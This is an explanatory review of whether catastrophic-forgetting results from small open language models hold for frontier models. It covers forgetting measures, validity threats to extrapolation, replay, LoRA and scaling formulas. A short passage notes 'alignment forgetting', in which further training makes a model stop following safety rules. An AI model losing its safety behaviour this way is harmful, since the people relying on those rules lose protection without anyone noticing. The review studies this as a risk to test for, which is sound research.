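# Do forgetting results from small open language models hold for frontier models, and how to test it

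## Forgetting, and the gap between the models studied and the models used

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large and sudden loss of existing abilities when it is trained on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported it in 1989 in networks that learned one task after another. It matters for large language models because developers and users keep training them after the first version is finished, to add a language, a profession or a year of news. Most experiments on forgetting use models that anyone can download, with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The most capable models probably have more than 100 billion, and most of their developers don't release them or publish their size. It is uncertain how far findings from the smaller models hold for the most capable ones.

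### How a model learns, and why it forgets

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and changes the parameters in small steps to make the actual next token more probable. This lowers the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss would be about 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, and zero if the model were perfect.

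Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The most common form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses example answers written by people or by another model. Continual learning is a broader term for training a model further, in one or more stages, while trying to keep what it could already do. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), divides continual learning into continual pretraining on raw text, continual fine-tuning on a series of tasks, and continual alignment, where the preferences and safety rules themselves change. Forgetting is a loss of earlier ability after such training, and retention is how much of that ability remains.

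Training causes forgetting because each step moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch of text, and the same parameters support everything else the model can do. The loss on a batch of contract law doesn't measure French grammar, so if a step improves the first and harms the second, nothing corrects the harm. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed this mathematically for a one-layer model that stores simple facts. In their analysis, the parameters settle around values that depend on how often tokens occur together in the current training text, regardless of where the parameters started. If that text contains none of the old facts, the parameters end up storing none of them. Real training runs usually stop well before that point, so the result shows the direction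 of the change but not its size.

Replay, the most direct remedy, mixes old data into the new training data. Where the old data is unavailable, text generated by the model itself can take its place. In the same analysis, replay works because it changes the end point of training. If new text makes up a share α of the mixture, the old associations keep a weight of 1 − α. An older remedy, penalising changes to important parameters, only slowed the forgetting.

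Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, adding their product to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 16 trains only 131,072. The model can still forget, because it runs on the sum of the original weights and the trained product. In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) continued training GPT-2 Medium, a pretrained model with about 355 million parameters, on six kinds of text in turn. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose on the earlier kinds by an average of about 54% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 39% with LoRA at the high rank of 256. Each figure comes from a single run.

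### Three ways to measure forgetting

A researcher can measure the loss on old text before and after the new training. This needs no answer key and registers small changes, but it averages over tokens and so hides what sort of failure has occurred. One of Ganguli's comparison models had the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and learned prose first, then Python, then mathematics. After the Python stage it continued an English sentence about the history of artificial intelligence with Python source code. Over the whole sequence the perplexity on earlier domains rose by about 37%, a number from which nobody would guess at such behaviour. (That network started from random weights and saw only 500 million tokens per stage, far fewer than a released model of its size, so the case says little about how severe the problem would be in practice.)

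Benchmark accuracy is easier to interpret. Researchers give the model the same test questions before and after further training and report the drop in the percentage correct. For a sequence of tasks, they usually take the score on each earlier task at the end of the sequence, subtract the score on that task just after the model learned it, and average the differences. A negative average indicates forgetting, while a positive one indicates backward transfer, which means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks. Chen, Sun and colleagues also define a forgetting rate, which measures the fall from each task's best earlier score and so includes gains that the model made after first learning the task and then lost.

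Both summaries let gains cancel losses. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an update may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. If the questions test separate facts, the gains don't compensate a user who needed one of the lost answers. The alternative is to compare answers item by item, counting how many went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) uses these two counts as its measures of forgetting and backward transfer.

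The choice of measure matters most when the models differ in ability, as small and large ones usually do. Suppose an update destroys half of a model's accuracy above chance on a test with four options per question, where guessing yields 25%. A model that scored 30% loses 2.5 of its 5 points above chance, and a model that scored 75% loses 25 of its 50. Both lose the same proportion, but raw accuracy would show the stronger model forgetting ten times as much. Harmon and colleagues give a formula for the most a model can forget. If a model with accuracy a either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, it knows a share (k·a − 1)/(k − 1) of the answers, which is 6.7% for the first model and 66.7% for the second.

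Item-by-item counts have the opposite bias. On the same assumption, the model at 30% guesses on 93% of the questions. If an update only reshuffles its guesses, 17.5% of all its answers will go from right to wrong even though it has lost no knowledge, compared with 6.25% for the model at 75%. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the changes that guessing would produce. Without a correction for guessing, accuracy drops understate a weak model's forgetting and item-by-item counts overstate it, so two studies of the same models could report opposite effects of size.

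None of these measures shows whether the knowledge is gone. A model may still hold a fact but fail to produce it because the new training changed how it responds to questions, a possibility Harmon and colleagues allow for when interpreting their own counts. The effect may be the same for users, but the difference matters a lot to someone trying to repair the model, because a new prompt or a little further training might bring the answer back.

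### Size, access and architecture

Large size, closed access and a particular kind of architecture each hinder research in a different way. These properties vary independently, but discussions of "frontier models" tend to conflate them.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whatever its size. Some are now enormous, such as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported in July that the company had published the full weights under a licence that lets users modify and fine-tune them. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the model came just behind the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Closed models are not always large. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*,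 include Anthropic's closed Haiku 4.5 in their comparison of small models.

The obstacle to training a large open model is hardware. Willison (2026) reports that the Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, which would fill about twenty processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any training began. The hardware is available to those with enough money, and hosted services that train trillion-parameter models for a fee reduce the cost. In a Thomson Reuters project, Chen, Parker and colleagues retrained all the weights of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on a cluster of at most 368 processors.

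Developers of closed models let outsiders use them only through the developers' own services, so outsiders cannot inspect the weights or choose freely how to train the models. They also cannot be sure what they are testing. Chen, Parker and colleagues could not rule out that providers route requests in ways customers do not see.

Model size is harder to define when architectures differ. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component that selects a few of them for each token, so only some of the parameters are active at a time. Most of the very large open models use this design, as do some smaller ones, including the three whose dimensions appear in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026). The table compares these three with the larger models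 above and one dense model.

| Open-weight model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (dense) | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Qwen3.5-397B has about fifty times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and about twice as many active parameters. For Kimi K3, the same ratios are 350 and 13. Anyone who extends a trend from small dense models to these systems has to choose which count to use as model size, and the choice changes the length of the extrapolation by a factor of more than twenty.

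### What the studies cover

The survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues gives a rough picture of the models researchers train. It lists the base models of 21 representative papers on continual pretraining and 18 on continual fine-tuning. The largest size listed for the pretraining papers is 70 billion parameters, which appears in two of them, and the largest for the fine-tuning papers is 8 billion. Many entries name only a model family, such as LLaMA-2, so these figures may miss a few larger experiments. The survey also compares seven methods itself, using T5-Large, which has under a billion parameters, and cautions that larger models of the now-standard design may behave differently.

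Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about their results in *CurLL*. They built a synthetic curriculum modelled on what children learn between the ages of five and ten, and trained a 135-million-parameter model on it one stage at a time. The model did well on later stages but worse on earlier ones than a model trained on all the stages mixed together. They write that forgetting and transfer "may differ significantly at scale" and that their conclusions may not fully hold even for a model with a billion parameters. Kimi K3 has roughly 20,000 times as many parameters as the model they trained.

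Wang and colleagues tested their theory on multi-layer models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, citing the cost of training larger ones. In their large controlled experiments, where they chose exactly which facts to train the model on and when, they used models of at most 1 billion parameters.

Ganguli proposes an addition to the standard architecture that is meant to prevent forgetting without replay. Ganguli claims in the paper's subtitle to do this "at LLM scale", and tests the method on models from about 398 million to about 9 billion parameters, a wider range than most. But Ganguli states that it has "not been demonstrated at frontier scale", defined in the paper as 70 billion parameters and above. Outsiders cannot easily test it at that scale because the details of the mechanism are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

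In these statements, the researchers acknowledge that they studied a limited range of models. None of the statements is evidence that large models forget differently. The researchers who give a reason for the limit cite cost.

People who update deployed models have to act in the meantime. Ganguli lists typical reasons for an update, such as a new language, a new dialect of code or a new body of regulation. Nearly all of these people lack the resources to train again from scratch, whereas the final training run for the larger Thomson model cost less than $450,000, within a development budget of about $40 million. Such a team must decide how much old data to replay and whether to use LoRA or retrain every weight, but most published guidance comes from models a fiftieth of the size or less. If large models forget less than small ones, heavy replay wastes computing time and dilutes the new material.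 If they forget more, or forget different things, an update may remove an ability that nobody thought to test. That ability can be a safety behaviour. Chen, Sun and colleagues use "alignment forgetting" for cases in which a model stops complying with a rule after later training.

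## What it means for a small-model result to transfer

A team updating a very large model may want an experiment on a small one only as a warning that fine-tuning on medical records will harm the large model's mathematics, or it may want to know how many points the large model will lose. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021), a philosophical account of carrying causal findings from one population to another, separates whether an intervention will have some effect in the new population from whether the effect will be similar and how large it will be. More precise conclusions generally need stronger assumptions and more evidence to support them.

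For forgetting, five kinds of transfer are worth distinguishing. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What carries over | What must hold at both sizes | What a team could then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | The update harms old abilities (or improves them) | Whether to expect forgetting at all |
| Ranking of methods | The same method forgets least | Which method to use |
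| Mechanism | Forgetting has the same cause | Which kind of remedy to try |
| Best settings | The same settings, such as the share of replay, work best | Which settings to copy |
| Size of the effect | The model loses the same amount | Whether the loss is acceptable |

### Where each kind of transfer holds or fails

The direction of an effect can stay the same across model sizes. In *RL's Razor* (2025), SFT on science questions improved the new skill and damaged older ones in Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But the direction can also change with size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of several sizes to give answers that people prefer. On standard test questions asked without worked examples, this training lowered the average score of the small models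 and raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers warn in a footnote that work on small models alone could "lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models".

Two training methods can both improve a model at every size tested, yet rank differently at different sizes. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT raised accuracy by 23.2 points, and SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised it by 7.5. At 7 billion, SimPO raised accuracy by 10.0 points and SFT by only 0.6. These are gains on the new task. For forgetting, the corresponding question is whether SFT causes more of it than reinforcement learning at every size, and researchers dispute that even for small models.

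A ranking can also hold for different reasons at different sizes. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes of forgetting. A model close to the limit of what its parameters can store has to overwrite something to learn. A model with room to spare can still forget if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is high. Replay reduced forgetting in both cases, so it would rank above plain fine-tuning either way. But strong replay kept the nearly full models from learning the new material to the target level. Someone who had studied only those models would expect a trade-off that doesn't exist in models with room to spare. Size alone doesn't determine which case applies, because among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained on more text forgot more.

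*CMR Scaling Law* (2024) found that the best training mixture changes with model size while the underlying trade-off stays the same. It studied continued pretraining on a mixture of general and specialised text, and sought the highest share of specialised text that keeps the loss on general text within a chosen tolerance. Such a share existed at every size tested, but it rose slightly with model size. A team that copied the small model's share to a larger model would therefore use slightly less specialised text than the tolerance allows.

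Finally, a setting can carry over while the size of the effect changes a great deal. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters, and recommend 1% replay as a rule of thumb throughout. They fitted this formula to their results:

rise in pretraining loss = A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

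N is the number of parameters, D the number of fine-tuning tokens and p the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. With the constants for scientific papers and 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the formula gives a rise in loss for the smallest model of 0.68 without replay and 0.22 with 1% replay. For the largest model, the loss rises by 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with 1% replay. Adding 1% replay thus reduces the rise by 0.46 in the smallest model and 0.04 in the largest.

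Other studies differ on whether size matters this much. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that larger models were consistently more resistant to forgetting, whereas *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most of the abilities it measured. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), replay helped about equally at all model sizes tested. Harmon and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues as evidence that forgetting grows with scale, but *RL's Razor* cites an earlier version of the same study as evidence that forgetting shrinks with scale.

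### Transfer as a gap between two effects

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, provide a notation that makes these claims precise. They treat research on large models as causal inference, which means comparing what happens after a change with what would have happened without it. They define the effect of a change as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

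Here ψ (psi) is the training recipe, which covers everything the developer controls, including the architecture, data and learning rate. The treatment a is a change to that recipe, and y is the measured outcome, with y(a) for the outcome with the change and y(∅) for the outcome without it. E is the average over random variation between runs, and the bar means "given this recipe". The result, τ (tau), is the treatment effect.

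Suppose the recipe fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on contract law, the treatment adds 5% replay, and the outcome is accuracy on a test of the mathematics it knew before. If the model averages 52% without replay and 60% with it, the treatment effect τ is 8 points. We could instead choose the fine-tuning itself as the treatment and compare it with leaving the model alone. If the untouched model scored 62%, τ for fine-tuning without replay is −10 points. Both effects describe forgetting, but one could transfer to a larger model without the other.

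Transfer across scale is then a claim about the gap

τ(a, y; ψ_large) − τ(a, y; ψ_small)

König and colleagues call the small recipe externally valid when the gap is zero, but many decisions need less than that. The direction transfers if the two effects have the same sign. A ranking transfers if the method with the larger τ at one size also has the larger τ at the other, and settings transfer if the same value of a gives the best result at both sizes. The framework also allows for effects that change predictably with size, in which case a small-model estimate is usable together with a rule for the change. The formula doesn't include mechanism, so it can't distinguish between two models that each lose five points for different reasons.

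The gap in forgetting between the weak and the strong model also depends on the units. In the earlier example, an update halves each model's accuracy above chance, so the strong model loses many more points than the weak one, even though both lose the same proportion.

### Four ways a conclusion can fail

Researchers might fine-tune an open 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 medical questions, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning, using LoRA both times. They might find that the SFT version loses six more points than the reinforcement learning version on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and conclude that a hospital customising a closed frontier model should avoid SFT. König and colleagues group the possible faults in such an argument under four types of validity, which they adapt from the social sciences.

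Statistical validity means that the estimate is reliable. With one run per method, researchers can't tell a six-point difference from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the runs helps only if the repeats actually differ. Li found that a software fault had made supposedly independent repeats identical, and after fixing it measured standard deviations of up to 2 points. Small tests also add noise. One tool-use test in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) has 97 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about one percentage point.

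Internal validity requires that the treatment caused the difference. Controlled experiments usually establish this, but here the two methods might also have used different learning rates. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the tool-use task with two SFT configurations. The one with the lower learning rate and fewer examples per step scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. That 9.27-point gap is larger than the difference the imagined researchers attribute to SFT.

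A genuine effect has external validity if it also holds for the model of interest. The hospital's model differs from the test model in size, but also in its pretraining data, architecture and earlier fine-tuning, most of which its developer keeps secret. A finding could hold for a much larger model of the same family but fail for another developer's model of any size. The small model also cannot lose an ability it never had. König and colleagues make the general point that a behaviour cannot be studied in models too small to show it. If only the frontier model can work through a difficult diagnosis, the 8-billion-parameter model provides no evidence on whether fine-tuning would damage that skill.

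Construct validity depends on whether the treatment and outcome in the experiment represent the ones being asked about. The developer's fine-tuning service may train the model differently than the researchers did, and answering a multiple-choice test is very different from writing discharge letters.

### Changing the model, the treatment or the outcome

König and colleagues use "proxy" for any cheaper substitute. A proxy model threatens external validity. A proxy treatment (a′) or proxy outcome (y′) threatens construct validity, even if the researchers run the experiment on exactly the right model. The imagined study uses all three at once. If both outcomes are on the same scale, the total error splits into three parts:

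- Model: τ(a, y; ψ_large) − τ(a, y; ψ_small)
- Treatment: τ(a, y; ψ_small) − τ(a′, y; ψ_small)
- Outcome: τ(a′, y; ψ_small) − τ(a′, y′; ψ_small)

The researchers could measure the treatment and outcome parts without access to a frontier model, because both involve only the small model. They would apply the intended training method to the 8-billion-parameter model and test it on realistic work. The only remaining unknown would be the effect of changing the model.

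Researchers often use LoRA as a proxy for training all the weights. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared the two on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full training did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full training's improvement. LoRA is therefore a close substitute for measuring how well a model learns a new task, but the evidence on forgetting conflicts. Ganguli's GPT-2 Medium forgot less with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 205-million-parameter model trained by Marek and colleagues learned less and forgot more with LoRA. Marek and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA worked best at about 0.001, roughly 33 times the best rate for full training, so an unsuitable learning rate, rather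 than LoRA itself, may explain the poor result.

Privacy researchers often use a proxy treatment to estimate what a model memorises from one pass through its pretraining data. They fine-tune a finished model on the same documents several times. König and colleagues argue that this overstates memorisation, because repetition strengthens it and models typically soon forget examples seen early in pretraining. A forgetting experiment that teaches facts by repetition and then measures how long the model retains them risks the same error.

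Proxy outcomes can miss most of the forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked nine earlier abilities and found that most of the loss was in tests where the model writes out its answer, such as coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed comparatively stable. The reversal that Li reports also depends on the choice of outcome, because it comes from a strict scoring rule that requires answers in a set format. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO led SFT by 9.4 points under that rule, but the two were nearly tied under lenient scoring, at about 80.9% and 80.3%.

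### When theory or a trend could replace a large run

König and colleagues state that experiments on small models alone cannot establish whether results are predictable across scale. Someone has to check at a larger size, because many different curves fit any set of small-model results and diverge beyond it. In Li's strict scores, SimPO trailed SFT by 7.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 15.7 at 1.5 billion and 11.5 at 3 billion. It led at 7 billion, which no one could have predicted from those three results. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the general problem the extrapolator's circle, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. A researcher seems to need knowledge of the target to show that a stand-in is suitable, but the stand-in was supposed to provide that knowledge.

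König and colleagues accept that theory or a record of successful predictions can support an extrapolation. Such a record exists for the loss after pretraining. Requiring a large run in every case would make small-model research useless to anyone who can't afford one. A smooth trend could reasonably replace a large run if trends of the same kind had already predicted the same outcome in larger models, and if the new case were not far outside the measured range.

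The forgetting formula of Bethune and colleagues doesn't yet meet that standard, although its typical error for scientific papers is only about 0.5%. Their largest model is 31 times the size of their smallest, and a model with 100 billion parameters would be 79 times the size of their largest. For the example above without replay, the formula predicts a rise of about 0.062 at that size, of which 0.06 is the constant E, so the forecast for a frontier model would depend almost entirely on a term that does not vary with size. Trends can also change with scale. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for large pretraining runs is higher than a straight line through smaller runs (on logarithmic axes) would predict.

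Theory has a better record of predicting which settings transfer. *TACO* (2026) derives a rule for its own fine-tuning method under which the best learning rate should not change with model size. The same rate was best for every model tested, from 1.3 to 32 billion parameters, though only on short classification tasks. O'Neill and colleagues instead relied on a measured pattern and applied their LoRA rate of 0.001 without further tuning to mixture-of-experts models with 80 and 235 billion parameters. It worked, but they tried no other LoRA rates on those models, so a better one may exist. Setting the rate too high also hurt some models more than others. At a rate of 0.003, all 16 runs of Llama 3.1 8B failed to improve on the untouched model, compared with 22 of 128 runs for the other eight models. A theory may also cover only some of the differences between small and large runs. In *Completed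 Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), the best learning rate carried over from a 58-million-parameter model to one of 483 million with a small penalty, but not to runs with more training steps.

All these rules are designed to minimize loss on the training material, but the settings that do so can be poor for retention. When Joshi and colleagues chose SFT settings for a science task by new-task accuracy alone, they gained 2.2 points on that task and lost 7.1 more points of earlier ability than when they also considered retention. A rule for retention would need separate theoretical or empirical support.

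Steel avoids the circle by comparing intermediate stages of the process where they can be studied in the target. Aflatoxin, a mould poison, causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice, and nobody could ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resemble. Researchers instead compared how the three species break the poison down. Mice neutralise it very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so the rat was the better model for humans.

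For forgetting, one candidate for such a stage is how far fine-tuning shifts the model's output probabilities on the new task, which *RL's Razor* identifies as the driver of forgetting. If shift and forgetting were related in the same way in small models and in one or two large open ones, the small-model findings that depend on this relation would gain support without repeating every comparison at full size. Some convenient measurements would not serve this purpose. Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how far the parameters moved or how the training loss fell between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not.

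## Theory and models trained from scratch

Released models of different sizes also differ in their amount of training text, learning rates, and later training stages. If a larger model forgets less, any of these differences could be the reason. Researchers who train models from random weights can vary one factor at a time, but few can afford to do so above about a billion parameters. Many of the most informative experiments use models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

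### Where the view that larger models forget less comes from

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) studied image networks and transformers as they learned tasks in sequence. Pretrained networks resisted forgetting far better than networks that started from random weights, and their resistance improved systematically with model size and with pretraining dataset size. Later experiments support the finding about model size more than the one about data.

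Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, studied forgetting within a single training run, in models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model once on a batch of held-out text, then returned to the ordinary training text, a Wikipedia collection of about 103 million tokens repeated many times. As training continued, they tracked how often the model's top prediction for a token in the batch was correct. This share fell quickly, then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models.

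The result is limited as evidence about continual learning because the held-out batch came from the same source as the rest of the text, so no model had to adapt to new material. Tirumala and colleagues distinguish their set-up from catastrophic forgetting. A larger model would also predict more of the batch correctly than a smaller one even if neither had seen it, so part of the higher floor is probably general skill. The result also depends on the measure used, because in many of the runs perplexity kept rising after the share of correct predictions had levelled off.

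Larger networks may forget less for a geometric reason. Two random directions in a space with n dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million parameters and about 0.000003 for 100 billion. If training steps were random, a step for one task would therefore be less likely to undo a step for another in a larger network. But all texts share vocabulary and grammar, so the steps they produce are far from random. The argument suggests a tendency but doesn't give a usable estimate of its size.

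### Room in the parameters

Capacity is easier to test. Marek and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a transformer language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and compared it with one trained on only 20 per parameter, close to the amount that makes best use of a fixed computing budget.

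They then fine-tuned both models on Spanish. To preserve the models' English, they had each model generate text before fine-tuning and penalised any change in its predictions on that text, which is a form of replay. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the trade-off depended on the strength of the penalty. Separate training runs on different mixtures of English and Spanish confirmed that a model this small cannot reach a low loss on both languages.

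In another experiment, Marek and colleagues trained models of several sizes to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned each towards the same loss on Spanish. The larger models forgot less. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss. The larger models were therefore trained on fewer tokens per parameter, which also leaves more spare capacity. Marek and colleagues attribute the result to spare capacity, but they inferred capacity from size and pretraining loss and did not measure how much information the models held.

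Replay affected forgetting more than model size did. In a test that trained models on educational web pages and then on mathematics, Marek and colleagues measured forgetting as lost pretraining, so a model rated at 90% does as well on the old text as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Among models that started with equal loss, the larger ones again retained more. Adding the penalty removed most of the forgetting at every size, though larger models kept a small advantage.

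Most of these models had at most 46 million parameters. The one experiment on a billion-parameter model showed less sign of a hard limit. Marek and colleagues used about 200,000 examples to teach Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model, to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. When they trained it with the penalty on self-generated text, the model lost almost nothing on three tests of science and general knowledge. Limited capacity also cannot explain all forgetting in somewhat larger models. Joshi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B forgot catastrophically under some fine-tuning settings, but learned the new task about as well under others with little or no forgetting.

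### Why long pretraining makes a model fragile

More pretraining makes a model better, but it can make the fine-tuned version worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues showed this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) using OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points during pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies on a set of conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it was about 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

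The saved copies came from one training run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the finished weights, the same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. Noise contains nothing to learn, so this rise cannot have come from new knowledge replacing old. The parameters had become easier to damage, perhaps because the models' output depended on more of them.

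Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network. Such a network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, in order of strength, and learning pattern n, with strength σₙ, lowers the loss by σₙ². But each learned pattern is also something that noise can disturb. If the noise in every weight has variance γ² and the network has width d, learning pattern n changes the loss of the disturbed network by at least

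(2dγ² − σₙ)·σₙ

Once the strength of the next pattern falls below 2dγ², learning it makes the disturbed network worse, even though it still improves the undisturbed one. Larger disturbances make this happen earlier. Fine-tuning may not move each weight by the same amount at every width, so the width term in the formula does not imply that wide language models are more fragile.

Fine-tuning the small language models gave similar results. At a fixed learning rate, the longer a model had pretrained, the more fine-tuning raised its perplexity on general web text. A lower learning rate can offset this, but the model sometimes learns the new task less well. Even with the learning rate that worked best for the new task, very long pretraining worsened the final perplexity on web text in four of six tasks.

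This may partly reconcile their findings with those of Ramasesh and colleagues. In the small models, perplexity after a disturbance first fell with longer pretraining and then rose. An experiment that covered only the fall would show that more pretraining data helps. But the damage, measured as the change in perplexity caused by the disturbance, grew throughout, so some disagreement about data may remain.

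Fragility also depends on how the developer optimises the model. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for parameter values whose close neighbours also give a low loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models pretrained this way forgot less than models pretrained with a standard optimiser when both reached the same performance on the new task. The advantage did not shrink as models grew from 20 to 150 million parameters, each pretrained on about 800 tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues found that a high learning rate in pretraining also reduced later forgetting. Two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can therefore forget different amounts, and developers of closed models rarely publish the settings that would explain the difference.

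### The confound in released models

If crowding and fragility both grow with tokens per parameter, comparisons between small and large released models have a serious problem, because developers train small models far beyond the point that makes best use of the training budget. They do this because small models are cheap to run. Marek and colleagues put the top of the range at 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 36 trillion tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The last row of the table is a worked example that assumes a trillion-parameter model with as much training text as Llama-3-8B and the same share of active parameters as Kimi K3.

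| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model at the top of the range | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 3,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 3 trillion | 430 |
| Trillion-parameter example | 1 trillion (37 billion active) | 15 trillion | 15 (400 per active parameter) |

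At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the smallest model in the table could store one bit for every 15,000 to 30,000 training tokens, and the trillion-parameter model could store one for every 4 to 8. Neither model is necessarily full, because much of any text is repetitive or predictable and doesn't need to be stored token by token, but the small one is thousands of times closer to the limit. If only active parameters matter, the difference shrinks to a factor of about 150. The experiments on crowding and fragility used dense models, so they don't show whether to count total or active parameters.

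Small released models could therefore forget more than frontier models because they have had more training for their size. In that case, a team that measured forgetting on an 8-billion-parameter model would overestimate the damage to a very large one.

Springer and colleagues saw no harm from long pretraining in OLMo-7B, which was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Its size may have protected it, or it may have had too few tokens per parameter for the harm to appear. The harm in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, and a model with 7 billion parameters would need 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. The experiment stopped well short of that, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

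The amount of new text creates a similar ambiguity, because researchers usually fine-tune every model on the same data, which gives a large model less new text per parameter. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) tested Pythia, a series of open models of different sizes, and measured a rise in loss of 3.1 in the 160-million-parameter model and 0.10 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Both models received the same number of new tokens, so the larger one received 75 times fewer per parameter. With more new text, the largest models also began to forget. The paper calls their forgetting "deferred rather than absent" and attributes their apparent stability to being "underfed".

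### Size when tokens per parameter stay nearly constant

Bethune and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of model size. They aimed for 100 pretraining tokens per parameter in each of their five models, but the actual budgets work out to about 124 for the smallest and 79 for the largest. They ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments across twelve kinds of text, with up to 30 million tokens of new material and up to 5% replay. Larger models still forgot less, while the smaller ones lost as much as 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining.

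In their forgetting formula, the number of parameters N and the share of replay p appear together in the denominator:

((1 + B·p)·N)^α

The exponent α ranges from 0.32 for general web pages to 0.81 for old books. Ignoring the constant E, a model ten times larger would therefore forget about half as much in the first case and less than a sixth as much in the second.

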